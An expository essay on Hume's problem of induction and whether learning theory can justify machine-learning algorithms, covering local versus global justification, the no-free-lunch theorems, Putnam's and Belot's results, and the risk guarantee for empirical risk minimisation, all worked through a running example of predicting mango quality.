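# Local and global justification of induction, and whether justifying a learning algorithm reduces to Hume's problem

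## Hume's argument and two senses of justifying an induction

An inductive inference runs from observed cases to unobserved ones. For example, people infer that the next loaf of bread will nourish them because bread has done so in the past. The problem of induction is to say what, if anything, justifies such inferences. The Scottish philosopher David Hume raised it in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and gave a shorter version in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Philosophers still disagree about whether it has a solution and how much depends on one. Bertrand Russell wrote that if nobody can solve it, "there is no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*.

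Hume's problem also arises in machine learning. A learning algorithm takes in a record of past cases and predicts new ones, so *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes machine learning as automated induction, adding that its practical success has not eliminated the philosophical problem. Machine learning also has a mathematical theory, in which researchers prove that certain algorithms are good under certain assumptions. It is less clear how much such a proof helps someone decide whether to believe a prediction, since some of the assumptions are themselves claims about cases that nobody has observed.

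### The argument in steps

Hume held that inferences from the observed to the unobserved proceed on one general assumption, namely that the cases we have not experienced resemble the cases we have. This is the uniformity principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument in eight premises and five conclusions, which condense to six steps:

1. Arguments are of two kinds. Demonstrative arguments work by reasoning alone, and probable arguments draw on experience.
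2. The inference from "every A so far has been B" to "the next A will be B" presupposes the uniformity principle.
3. A demonstrative argument establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction. Anyone can deny the uniformity principle without contradiction, so no demonstrative argument establishes it.
4. Every probable argument for the uniformity principle presupposes that same principle, and an argument may not presuppose what it sets out to prove. So no probable argument establishes it either.
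5. It follows that there is no argument for the principle at all, and hence no chain of reasoning from the observed As to the next one.
6. An inference with no chain of reasoning behind it has no justification. So the inference to the next A has none.

Steps 3 and 4 are the two horns of Hume's dilemma. The first horn is that we can coherently conceive of nature changing. As Hume put it, "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change", and a loaf that looks exactly like yesterday's could turn out to be poisonous. The second horn addresses the usual reply, that induction has worked well so far. It has, but inferring that it will keep working is another induction, and whoever makes it is "taking that for granted, which is the very point in question". *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) observes that people commonly defend the assumptions built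 into a machine-learning method in the same way, by pointing to earlier problems on which those assumptions succeeded.

One can drop step 2 and apply the dilemma directly to a single inference. The next loaf could fail to nourish without contradiction, and an argument from experience that it will nourish looks circular, though without step 2 the circularity has to be stated more carefully. Dropping the step matters because some philosophers, including Elliott Sober, deny that all inductions share one principle.

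Step 6 is the most disputed as a reading of Hume. Don Garrett and David Owen take him to be making only a psychological claim, that reasoning does not produce our expectations. Hume held that custom produces them, a natural instinct that he thought might be less prone to error than reasoning. Even so, most readers have taken the argument as a case for scepticism, and a justification of induction has to answer the sceptical argument whether or not it was Hume's.

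### Rules that justify rules

Hume framed his problem in terms of mental operations and confined it to reasoning about causes and effects. Norton (2021), in *The Problem of Induction*, describes how twentieth-century philosophers removed both restrictions. Russell and Wesley Salmon treated the problem as a logical question about which propositions support which others, regardless of how anyone thinks. In this version, the problem is to justify a rule of inference, such as the rule for inferring "all As are B" from "some As are B".

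Someone who defends that rule by pointing out that it has worked before is using the rule to support itself, which is Hume's circle again. If they appeal to a different rule instead, that second rule is also inductive, so it needs a third to justify it, the third needs a fourth, and the series has no end. Karl Popper gave the fullest statement of this regress. For example, a fruit buyer who trusts the rule "what has held of this stall's fruit will go on holding" might support it with a rule about rules, such as "buying rules that have served people well keep serving them well", but she would then need a reason to trust rules about rules.

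Norton finds this regress fanciful, because even the first step or two are strained and nobody in practice keeps a third-level rule in reserve. That seems right as a description of how people reason, but it does not help the defender much. Someone who stops after one step still has an unsupported rule, and the fact that nobody goes further does not support it.

### Why fallibility is a different problem

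Hume's conclusion is easily confused with the weaker claim that inductions sometimes fail. The ancient Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus made the weaker claim when he noted that most animals move the lower jaw, and that anyone who concluded that all of them do would be wrong about the crocodile, which he believed moves the upper one. Norton calls such worries "inductive anxiety" and sets them aside. Inferences that go beyond their evidence can always fail, but they remain useful if failures are rare enough to tolerate, as when someone picks good fruit nine times out of ten.

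The sceptical conclusion is that she has no reason to expect nine out of ten in future, or five, or one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) point out in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that we can even suppose, without contradiction, that inductive inference is *unlikely* to give correct conclusions. Weakening the prediction from "the next one will be good" to "the next one will probably be good" therefore does not escape the argument, since the weaker claim also goes beyond the record. The record itself is not in doubt, because a Humean sceptic grants what we know from direct experience and what we can deduce from it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its article on skepticism.

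### Predicting a mango

A small example, modeled on Sterkenburg and Grünwald's example about bowls of oatmeal, makes it easier to see where the assumptions enter. A shopper wants to predict whether a market mango will be good before she cuts it open. She can check whether its skin is yellow or green, whether it feels soft or firm, and whether it is fragrant or has no smell, so there are eight possible kinds of mango. She has tasted thirty mangoes, which covered six of the eight kinds. Suppose for now that mangoes of the same kind always taste alike.

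| Skin | Feel | Smell | Her record | Rule: soft and fragrant | Rule: yellow and fragrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | soft | fragrant | good | good | good |
| yellow | soft | none | bad | bad | bad |
| yellow | firm | none | bad | bad | bad |
| green | soft | none | bad | bad | bad |
| green | firm | fragrant | bad | bad | bad |
| green | firm | none | bad | bad | bad |
| yellow | firm | fragrant | never tasted | bad | good |
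| green | soft | fragrant | never tasted | good | bad |

A *classifier* is a function that gives every possible case a label, here "good" or "bad". With eight kinds of mango and two labels, there are 2⁸, or 256, classifiers. Only four fit her record of thirty mangoes: the two in the table, a third that labels a mango good exactly when it is yellow, soft and fragrant, and a fourth that labels it good exactly when it is fragrant and also either yellow or soft. A *learning algorithm* is a fixed rule that takes the record of past mangoes, and sometimes other inputs, and returns a classifier or a prediction.

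Deduction can take her no further, which is the first horn of Hume's dilemma. If an algorithm still returns one of the four, its choice depends on something other than fit to the data, called its *inductive bias*. Every algorithm that works from data alone needs such a bias. The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results about what such algorithms cannot achieve, express this point mathematically.

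One way to supply a bias openly is to give the algorithm a *model* along with the data. A model here is a set of classifiers (or of probability distributions), though Sterkenburg (2023) notes in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that machine-learning researchers often use the word for the trained system instead. Empirical risk minimisation, a standard algorithm, takes a model and returns whichever of its classifiers makes the fewest mistakes on the data. Suppose the shopper believes that only feel and smell matter. Her model then contains the sixteen classifiers that ignore colour, and exactly one fits her record, the one that classifies a mango as good if it is soft and fragrant. If she instead believed that only colour and smell matter, her model would contain a different set of sixteen, and again exactly one would fit, the one that classifies a mango as good if it is yellow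 and fragrant. For a green, soft, fragrant mango, the same algorithm run on the same thirty mangoes predicts "good" with the first model and "bad" with the second.

What she cares about is how a classifier will do on fruit she has yet to buy. Its *risk* is the probability that it mislabels a newly drawn case. If X stands for the features of the next mango, Y for its true label and f for the classifier, then

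risk(f) = P(f(X) ≠ Y).

This definition also allows for mangoes that look alike but taste different, because the probability can be defined over labels as well as features. Risk can differ from the error rate on the data. Suppose that "soft and fragrant" is the right rule, that 4% of the stall's mangoes are green, soft and fragrant, and that 2% are yellow, firm and fragrant. The rule "yellow and fragrant" made no mistakes on the thirty mangoes she tasted, but it gets both of these kinds wrong, so its risk is 6%.

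To connect past performance with risk, learning theory usually adds the *i.i.d. assumption* (for "independent and identically distributed") that all cases, past and future, are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. For the shopper, this means that the stall does not change supplier, the season makes no difference, and one day's mango gives no extra information about the next day's once the distribution is fixed. Under this assumption, if green, soft, fragrant mangoes made up a tenth of the supply, the chance of meeting none in thirty draws would be 0.9³⁰, about 4%, so meeting none gives her some reason to think that they are rarer than that. She still has no reason to think that they are good, or bad. The assumption is also a limited uniformity principle, since it implies that the same process produces yesterday's and tomorrow's fruit, which her thirty mangoes do not entail.

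### Local and global justification

Whether the shopper has justified her prediction that the green mango is good depends on whether we mean global or local justification. The American philosopher Isaac Levi drew this distinction at the start of *Gambling with Truth* (1967). A globalist, in Levi's sense, wants to justify all the beliefs that a person holds at one time. Local justification is less demanding. It arises within a particular inquiry and may appeal to statements that the inquirer takes as settled for now, even though she may later have to give them up. *Evaluating Global and Local Theories of Induction* (Adler 1976) quotes Levi as writing that local justification appeals to evidence that "will include observation reports and theoretical assumptions", together with logic and mathematics.

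Levi's own theory of when to accept a belief shows how much an inquiry may take as given. Seidenfeld's *A retrospective on Isaac Levi* sets out the rule. The inquirer fixes a question with k possible answers, assigns each answer a probability, and chooses a degree of boldness b between 0 and 1, which reflects how much risk of error she will take to get an informative answer. She rejects every answer whose probability is below b/k and accepts that one of the rest is true. The shopper's question has two answers, "good" and "bad". If she gives "bad" a probability of 0.1 and sets b at 0.5, the threshold is 0.25, so she rejects "bad" and accepts "good". If she sets b at 0.1, the threshold is 0.05, so she rejects neither answer and suspends judgement. The rule determines what she should conclude given her question, probabilities and boldness, but it is not meant to show that someone with other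 probabilities would be mistaken.

Levi did not see this as a defect. Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, explains that Levi followed the pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce in holding that a person needs to justify changes in her beliefs, but not the beliefs she already has. In the tradition of Descartes, by contrast, the bare logical possibility of error is enough to make a belief doubtful. Levi's view is a reason to think that nobody has to meet the global demand before buying fruit or doing science. Hume's argument bears on the separate question of whether anyone *could* meet it.

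In *Hume and the Problem of Local Induction*, Bogdan (1976), who edited the collection *Local Induction*, went further and argued that Hume's problem grows out of ignoring theory. Things are similar only in certain respects, so "nature is uniform" means little until someone says in which respects and according to which theory. The green mango, for example, resembles fruit that was always bad in colour, but fruit that was always good in its combination of feel and smell, so expecting resemblance does not settle whether it is good. Nelson Goodman's paradox raises a related problem, that many incompatible patterns fit any set of observations. Adler, reviewing the volume, called the paradox a very powerful argument for local induction and regretted that the volume left it out. On Bogdan's account, evidence supports a claim relative to a theory, a context and a stage of inquiry. This is a good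 description of how evidence works, but it does not answer a sceptic who asks what supports the theory.

According to Adler, local grounds are what count when people claim knowledge in ordinary settings, and global grounds are what count in philosophical settings. He worried that if justification is always local, it becomes harder to explain how knowledge can grow objectively. Bogdan is impatient with this worry in *Two Turns in Induction* (posted online in 2015), a reply to another of Adler's papers. He writes that inductive knowledge does depend on its context and inputs, and that "to doubt or question it is reactionary".

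Levi's globalist wants to justify everything at once, but a narrower demand is enough to raise the difficulty for a single conclusion such as the shopper's. A local justification supports the conclusion while taking some assumptions of the inquiry for granted, whereas a global justification also justifies every assumption the conclusion depends on.

The shopper has a local justification. If she remembers the thirty mangoes correctly, colour makes no difference, and mangoes alike in feel and smell taste alike, then it follows that the green one is good. A friend may still ask why she ignores colour. She might answer that the stall sells Keitt, a variety that can stay green when ripe. In an ordinary setting that is a good answer, and if the friend doubts it he can ask the stallholder. But it is also a new induction, from the Keitt mangoes that growers have seen to the one in her hand, and it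 assumes that the variety is stable and the label reliable. She could defend those assumptions with some botany and the stallholder's record of honest dealing, but each defence would again take something for granted. Could continuing in this way, or some other kind of argument, turn her local justification into a global one?

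## The view that no learning algorithm is better justified than another

Suppose someone proved, by mathematics alone, that a certain learning algorithm predicts unseen cases well whatever the world is like. The shopper could run it on her thirty mangoes and defend the result by citing the proof, without saying anything about colour, varieties or the stallholder's honesty. Her justification would be global, because it would rest on no assumption about the world.

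In the 1990s the physicist David Wolpert and the computer scientist Cullen Schaffer proved theorems that rule this out for standard problems in machine learning. These are the original no-free-lunch theorems, a name that Wolpert credits to the computer scientist David Haussler. Wolpert also drew the stronger conclusion that, without assumptions about the world, no learning algorithm is better justified than any other, even a perverse one that returns the classifier with the *most* mistakes on the data.

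The theorems compare algorithms across *learning situations*. A learning situation is one way the world might be, as a learning problem describes it. In the mango example, it could be a complete labeling of the eight kinds as "good" or "bad". The algorithms are *data-only*, meaning their output depends only on the data.

### Three days of mangoes

Sterkenburg and Grünwald present the smallest version of the theorem, which is easy to check by hand. Suppose the shopper buys one mango a day for three days. Each morning she predicts whether that day's mango will be good, based only on how the earlier ones tasted. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories of good and bad mangoes.

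A prediction rule gives a prediction for every record she might have when she predicts. There are seven such records: the empty one on the first morning, two on the second and four on the third. There are two possible predictions for each record, so there are 2⁷, or 128, rules. The table shows how many mistakes three of them make. "Same as yesterday" predicts "good" on the first day and then repeats the previous day's result. Its opposite always makes the contrary prediction. "Always good" predicts "good" whatever the record.

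| History | Same as yesterday | Its opposite | Always good |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, good, good | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| good, good, bad | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| good, bad, good | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| good, bad, bad | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| bad, good, good | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| bad, good, bad | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| bad, bad, good | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| bad, bad, bad | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Every column contains one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3, and the same is true of the other 125 rules. This is because, for any rule, exactly one history produces each pattern of hits and misses. One such pattern is "miss, hit, miss". We know what the rule predicts on the first day, so we can infer from the miss how the first mango tasted. We then have the record for the second morning, which determines the rule's second prediction, and we can infer from the hit how the second mango tasted. The third day works in the same way. The eight histories therefore match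 the eight patterns one to one. One pattern has no misses, three have one, three have two and one has three.

If we define a rule's error as the share of its predictions that are wrong, every rule has error 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three and 1 in one. If all eight histories are equally probable, the expected error of every rule is

(1 × 0 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1 × 1) / 8 = 1/2,

which is what she would get by tossing a coin. Hedging does not improve the average. Suppose she gives "good" a probability of 1/2 every morning, and we count her error on each day as the probability she gave to the outcome that did not happen. Her error is then 1/2 in all eight histories, so she avoids the worst results but also gives up the best.

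A longer record makes no difference if we count histories equally. Of the 31-day histories, exactly two begin with thirty good mangoes, and the last mango is good in one and bad in the other, so thirty good mangoes give her no reason to expect another.

### Two kinds of mango she has never tasted

Wolpert and Schaffer studied classification, as when the shopper predicts taste from skin, feel and smell. We again assume that mangoes of the same kind always taste alike. Her record covers six of the eight kinds, which leaves four possible labellings of the other two. The next table lists these labellings and the error of three possible guesses on the two untasted kinds.

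| True rule | Yellow, firm, fragrant | Green, soft, fragrant | Guess "soft and fragrant" | Guess both bad | Guess both good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| soft and fragrant | bad | good | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| yellow and fragrant | good | bad | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| yellow, soft and fragrant | bad | bad | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| fragrant, and yellow or soft | good | good | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | **1/2** | **1/2** | **1/2** |

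Any algorithm she uses must label the two untasted kinds in one of four ways. Each way gets both labels right in one row, one label right in two rows, and neither right in one row, so every algorithm has an average accuracy of 1/2 across the four rows.

The result does not depend on her particular record. The 256 labellings of all eight kinds fall into 64 groups of four, where the labellings in each group agree on the six tasted kinds. Within a group the algorithm receives the same data and makes the same guess, so its average error is 1/2 in every group and therefore 1/2 over all 256.

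*A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (Schaffer 1994) describes this as a balance in which an algorithm's gains in some situations equal its losses in others. If we score an algorithm by how far it beats a coin toss, the guess "soft and fragrant" scores +1/2 in the first row, −1/2 in the second and 0 in the other two, for a total of zero.

### The general theorem

The full theorem also covers mangoes that look alike but taste different. A learning situation is now a probability distribution over kinds and tastes. For each kind x, let p(x) be the probability that a mango of that kind is good. Wolpert measured performance by *off-training-set risk*, the probability that a classifier mislabels a newly drawn mango, given that its kind does not appear in the training data. The theorem is that for every data-only algorithm A, and every sample size n smaller than the number of kinds,

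average over situations and samples of [off-training-set risk of A] = 1/2.

The average over situations is uniform, meaning each p(x) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The kinds of mango can occur in any proportions.

To prove this, suppose she has not tasted kind x. Her data come from other kinds, and the values of p for those kinds carry no information about p(x), so after seeing the data p(x) is still equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The algorithm is wrong with probability 1 − p(x) if it labels x "good" and with probability p(x) if it labels x "bad", and both average 1/2. This holds for each untasted kind, so it holds for any mixture of them.

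Most of learning theory uses ordinary risk, which also counts new mangoes of kinds she has already tasted. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, defends leaving these out as a way to separate generalising from remembering. The choice matters a lot with eight kinds, because most new mangoes would be of a familiar kind, but it often matters very little in larger problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider a problem with 40 yes/no features, all combinations equally common, and fewer than a million training examples. The two measures then differ on average by less than about one part in a million, because a new case almost never repeats an old one.

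### Cross-validation and its opposite

Wolpert's best-known example concerns cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms. The user holds back part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and counts its mistakes on the part held back. She repeats this with several different parts and adopts the candidate with the fewest mistakes. Anti-cross-validation, which nobody would recommend, is the same procedure except that she adopts the candidate with the most mistakes.

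Two candidate algorithms that Wolpert uses show how cross-validation and anti-cross-validation differ on the shopper's record. The majority algorithm gives every untasted kind the more common label in the data, and the minority algorithm gives it the less common one. The shopper has tasted one good kind and five bad ones. She holds back each of the six in turn and runs both algorithms on the other five. The majority algorithm always predicts "bad" and makes one mistake, on the good kind. The minority algorithm always predicts "good" and makes five mistakes. Cross-validation therefore selects the majority algorithm and labels both untasted kinds "bad", while anti-cross-validation selects the minority algorithm and labels both "good".

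These two guesses are in the last two columns of the table of labellings, and both average 1/2. Her record is consistent with the rule that a mango is good when it is fragrant and also either yellow or soft. If that rule is true, anti-cross-validation gets both kinds right and cross-validation gets both wrong.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, draws the general conclusion that for any two algorithms A and B there are, "loosely speaking", as many situations in which A has the lower expected error as in which B does, even if A is cross-validation and B is anti-cross-validation. As a consequence for learning theory, he shows that an inference most people would make is not valid without further assumptions. The inference is that a classifier will probably do well on new kinds of case if it makes few mistakes on a large training set and the algorithm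 chose it from a model that is not very rich. For instance, the rule "soft and fragrant" fits all thirty of the shopper's mangoes, but its average error on the two untasted kinds is 1/2, the same as for a rule that got all thirty wrong.

"As many" has to be taken loosely. In the table of histories, "same as yesterday" beats "always good" in two histories, by one mistake in one and two in the other, and loses in three, by one mistake each. The averages are equal because the wins and losses both total three mistakes. The theorem equates these totals, but the number of wins and losses can differ. The statement in *The Supervised Learning No-Free-Lunch Theorems* (Wolpert 2002) that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average" is therefore more accurate than a claim about how many situations favour each.

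To justify cross-validation formally, in Wolpert's sense, someone would have to prove that we can expect it to do better than its rivals on unseen cases. Given the result about averages, such a proof needs a premise about which learning situations are likely. But for any premise that favours cross-validation, another favours anti-cross-validation, and without evidence about the world we have no reason to prefer either premise. Wolpert therefore holds that a user has no formal justification for an algorithm until she shows that the actual situations suit it.

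Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995) objected in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* that a uniform average over situations is relevant only in "a uniformly random universe", which ours plainly is not. Wolpert answers that this does not tell anyone which algorithm to use, because a distribution can be non-uniform in many ways. He also proves that all algorithms again come out equal if we average over all the probability distributions that someone might assign to situations, instead of over the situations themselves. This second theorem adds less than it may seem to, because an algorithm's expected error under a distribution is a weighted sum of its errors in the separate situations, and averaging the weights evenly over all possible distributions gives every situation the same weight. The result is therefore the same as the uniform average over situations,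 and a critic who rejects that average can reject this one too.

Wolpert writes that some algorithms tend to do better than others in the real world because real situations are not uniformly distributed. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald note, he is emphatic about this difference in his 1996 paper, which concerns only what anyone can formally verify without assumptions about the true labelling. His view is therefore compatible with using cross-validation every day, and conflicts only with claiming to have proved, without any assumptions, that cross-validation is the better choice.

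### A theorem that needs no average

A more modest theorem avoids the dispute, because its conclusion does not mention an average over situations. It appears in the standard textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, and Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, has written a computer-checked version of the proof. Suppose there are at least twice as many possible kinds of case as training examples. Then for every data-only algorithm there is a learning situation in which

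- some classifier has a risk of zero, so the situation is not hopeless, and
- the algorithm's own expected risk is at least 1/4.

A second algorithm does perfectly in the same situation, namely the one that ignores the data and always returns the right classifier.

The number 1/4 comes from a counting argument. Suppose there are n training examples and 2n kinds of mango, all equally common. A sample of n mangoes covers at most n kinds, so at least half of the kinds remain untasted. For each untasted kind, half of the labellings that fit the sample make it good and half make it bad, so over all labellings the algorithm is wrong about it half the time. Its average risk is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which means that for at least one labelling its risk is 1/4 or more.

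The proof uses a uniform average over labellings only as a way of counting, so one can accept that a bad labelling exists without believing that all labellings are equally likely.

The bound gets worse for the learner as the number of kinds grows. If there are k times as many kinds as training examples, at least (k − 1)/k of the kinds remain untasted, and the bound is half that fraction, which is 0.45 when k = 10 and 0.49 when k = 50. MLweb's *No free lunch theorems* states the limiting case that for every algorithm and every sample size, there is a noiseless situation where the expected risk is as close to 1/2 as we like.

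Thirty mangoes and eight kinds are well outside the theorem's range. If the eight kinds were equally common, the chance of missing a given one in thirty draws would be (7/8)³⁰, or about 2%, and the same counting argument would show only that the risk under the worst labelling is at least about 1%. But if she also recorded each mango's weight, shape, stem and so on, until she had twenty yes/no features, there would be 1,048,576 kinds. Without further assumptions, she could learn about at most thirty of them from thirty mangoes.

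### Putnam's diagonal argument

Philosophers had a theorem of this type three decades before Wolpert and Schaffer. In 1963 Hilary Putnam published a proof directed against Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to construct an inductive logic, a formal system for calculating how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives the argument in a short modern form. It concerns a method that looks at an unending sequence of results, such as a mango every day for ever, and each day gives a probability that the next one is good. Putnam named two conditions that such a method should meet:

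- It should eventually detect every computable pattern, which means that on any sequence a computer program could generate, its probabilities for the true outcomes should approach 1.
- It should itself be computable, so that someone could actually follow it.

He then proved that no method meets both. Suppose that a method, M, is computable. We can build a sequence that defeats it:

1. Run M on the empty record. It gives "good" and "bad" probabilities that add up to 1, so at least one of them gets 1/2 or less. Let the first mango have that taste.
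2. Add the result to the record, run M again, and let the second mango have whichever taste M now gives 1/2 or less.
3. Continue in the same way for ever.
4. Because M is computable, these instructions are also a computer program, so the sequence they generate is a computable pattern.
5. On every single day M gave the true outcome a probability of 1/2 or less. Its probabilities therefore never approach 1, and it fails to detect this pattern.

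The defeating sequence can be very simple. For "same as yesterday", the construction gives bad, good, bad, good and so on, which extends the row with three mistakes in the table of histories. A person would notice the alternation within a week. For any M, another program that carries out the construction predicts the whole sequence without a mistake.

Putnam's result depends on the learner being computable. A learner who did not have to be computable could list all computable sequences, since each comes from a program and programs are finite strings of symbols. Each day she would predict using the first sequence on her list that agrees with the record. Every wrong sequence ahead of the true one would eventually disagree with the record, so she would make only finitely many mistakes. But no program can produce such a list. In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot (2024) finds that learning by enumeration,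 which always works on a countable family of sequences if we ignore computation, becomes severely limiting once we take computation into account. Putnam's result therefore holds even if we let the learner make the substantial assumption that nature follows some computable rule.

### Better, but no best

Putnam also remarked that any learning machine can be improved, and concluded that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine". Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, develops this idea into theorems about infinite sequences. In the simplest case, a rule predicts each term of a sequence from the earlier ones, and it succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes.

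Belot first shows that every rule fails on far more infinite sequences than it succeeds on. If a rule makes no mistakes after day N, the first N results and the rule's own predictions determine the rest of the sequence. Each finite record therefore leads to only one sequence on which the rule is right from then on. There are only countably many finite records, so the rule succeeds on at most countably many of the uncountably many infinite sequences.

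His "better-but-no-best" theorem says that for every rule there is another that succeeds wherever the first does and on other sequences too. For example, the rule "always good" succeeds on any sequence that is all good from some point on. A new rule can also handle the strict alternation good, bad, good, bad by counting its own mistakes. It predicts "good" while the count is even and follows the alternation while the count is odd, so every mistake makes it switch. On the alternation, it makes one mistake on day two, switches, and is right from then on. If one bad mango is followed by only good ones, it is wrong on day one, switches to the alternation, is wrong again on day two, switches back, and is right from then on. If either component eventually stops making mistakes on a sequence, the new rule does too, because any further mistakes would switch it to that component, where it would stay.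 The new rule can be improved in the same way, so there is no best rule.

The proof of the "evil twin" theorem pairs each rule with one that always makes the opposite prediction. If the original is right from some day onwards, its twin is wrong from that day onwards, so the two never succeed on the same sequence. For example, the twin of "same as yesterday" is "different from yesterday".

Never making another mistake might seem too strict a standard, so Belot also considers a weaker one, under which a rule succeeds if the share of its predictions that are mistaken falls to zero. Each rule now both succeeds and fails on too many sequences to list, so counting no longer separates success from failure. Belot instead uses a topological measure of size and explains it with a game. Two players, one who wants the rule to succeed and one who wants it to fail, take turns adding a block of results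 to a sequence. The player who wants it to fail can always win by adding, on each of her turns, results that the rule gets wrong until at least half of the whole sequence so far consists of mistakes. The share of mistakes then never settles at zero, whatever her opponent does. Belot proves similar results for methods that issue probabilities, and for computable methods that face only computable sequences.

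The better-but-no-best theorem is hard to reconcile with Wolpert's claim that all algorithms are equivalent. In Belot's setting, one rule can succeed everywhere another does and in other places too, which makes it better in a clear sense. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the theorems support a weaker statement, which does not depend on any average, that for every data-only algorithm there is a learning situation in which it does badly and another data-only algorithm does well. Whether this holds depends on the learning problem and the standard of success. If the only possibilities were that all mangoes are good or that all are bad, for example, the majority algorithm would be right about every untasted kind after a single mango, and no rival could do better. But the statement holds for the usual problems and standards in learning theory, and this rules out the proof the shopper hoped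 for, that one data-only algorithm does well whatever the world is like.

Empirical risk minimisation is no exception once she has chosen a model for it, because its output then depends only on the data. For example, if the true rule is "yellow and fragrant", it gets both untasted kinds wrong with the model that ignores colour, but both right with the model that ignores feel.

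## The view that algorithms are justified relative to a model

Empirical risk minimisation can get the same mango right with one model and wrong with another, so it makes little sense to call the procedure good or bad at predicting mangoes before the shopper has chosen a model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald use this observation to defend learning theory. The no-free-lunch theorems concern algorithms that take only data, but many standard algorithms also need a model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that such an algorithm can fairly be expected only to do well relative to whichever model the user supplies. Some algorithms provably meet this standard and their opposites provably do not, and in that sense the former are better justified.

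The defence is meant to solve a puzzle that Sterkenburg (2023) sets out for students in *Epistemology and theory of machine learning*. The no-free-lunch theorems suggest that picking the classifier with the fewest mistakes is no better than picking the one with the most. Yet learning theorists can prove that the first procedure is good, and they have no such proof for the second.

### Algorithms with a slot for a model

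A data-only algorithm is a function A(S) of the training data S. A model-dependent algorithm is a function A(S, F) that also takes a model F as input. For example, the instruction "return the classifier in F that makes the fewest mistakes on S" is incomplete until someone specifies F.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the no-free-lunch theorems apply once the user has fixed F. But they argue that the procedure with F left open is a different object, and that we should assess it differently. Similarly, a valid form of argument in logic leads from true premises to true conclusions, and nobody faults it because it can lead from false premises to false conclusions.

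They claim this for many algorithms but not all. Nearest-neighbour classification, for example, labels a new mango by a majority vote among the k most similar mangoes in the data, and it is hard to say what its model would be. Deep learning is an even harder case because the method and the model both shape the bias.

### The guarantee for empirical risk minimisation

Let F be a finite model with |F| classifiers, and suppose the user draws n training examples that satisfy the i.i.d. assumption. The distribution they come from can be anything. Let f* be the classifier in F with the lowest risk. The guarantee is that

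expected risk of the chosen classifier ≤ risk(f*) + √(ln|F| / 2n),

where the expectation is an average over all the samples the user might draw. The last term limits the *excess risk*, which is how much worse the chosen classifier is than the best one available in F. With 1,000 classifiers and 1,000 examples, ln|F| is about 6.91, and the square root of 6.91/2,000 is about 0.059. If the best of the 1,000 classifiers mislabels 10% of cases, the user can therefore expect to mislabel at most about 16%.

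The proof has four steps. A classifier's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong, and its gap is its risk minus its training error.

1. Take a single classifier f, chosen before seeing any data. Its mistakes on the n examples are like tosses of a biased coin, so its training error is probably close to its risk. Hoeffding's inequality makes this precise: for every η > 0, the expected value of exp(ηn × gap of f) is at most exp(η²n/8).
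2. The algorithm chooses *after* seeing the data, so it may pick a classifier that was merely lucky on them. We therefore need to control the largest gap in F. The exponential for the largest gap cannot exceed the sum of the exponentials for all the classifiers, so its expected value is at most |F| × exp(η²n/8).
3. Taking logarithms and dividing by ηn shows that the expected largest gap is at most ln|F|/(ηn) + η/8. This is smallest when η = √(8 ln|F| / n), where it equals √(ln|F| / 2n).
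4. The chosen classifier's risk is its training error plus its gap. Its training error is no higher than that of f*, because the algorithm minimises training error. The expected training error of f* is just its risk, because f* does not depend on the data. Adding the limit on the gap gives the guarantee.

The guarantee depends on the size of the model only through its logarithm, so it can still be informative when the model is large. If the model is too large, however, the guarantee is empty, as the last row of the table shows.

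| Model | Classifiers | Examples | Limit on expected excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mango rules that ignore colour | 16 | 30 | 0.21 |
| All rules for eight kinds of mango | 256 | 30 | 0.30 |
| A medium-sized model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.059 |
| The same model, more data | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.029 |
| A much larger model | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.083 |
| All rules for twenty yes/no features | 2 to the power 1,048,576 | 1,000 | 19 |

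Risk never exceeds 1, so a limit of 19 excludes no possible value. To bring the limit down to 0.1, the shopper would need about 36 million mangoes, or roughly 35 for every possible kind.

The guarantee is limited in two ways. First, it concerns what to expect before the data arrive, as Sterkenburg stresses in his paper on Occam's razor. If many shoppers each drew 1,000 examples and used the same model, their average excess risk would be at most about 0.059, but one of them could draw an unrepresentative sample and do much worse. Second, risk is an average over the whole supply. A classifier with a risk of 6% may be wrong about every green, soft, fragrant mango, so a low risk does not by itself support the prediction about the mango in the shopper's hand.

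### The rule that picks the most mistakes

The reverse rule returns the classifier in F with the *highest* training error. The same proof, with the signs changed, shows that its expected risk is within √(ln|F| / 2n) of the worst risk in F. Suppose the best of 1,000 classifiers has a risk of 10% and the worst has a risk of 70%. With 1,000 examples, empirical risk minimisation has an expected risk of at most about 16%, and the reverse rule has an expected risk of at least about 64%.

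So if neither rule is better justified than the other, aiming for the best classifier in one's model is no more sensible than aiming for the worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this "an aberration".

Together, the two limits imply that the reverse rule can have the lower expected risk only if the best and worst classifiers in F differ in risk by less than twice the limit, which here is about 0.12. In that case, the choice of classifier makes little difference to the risk.

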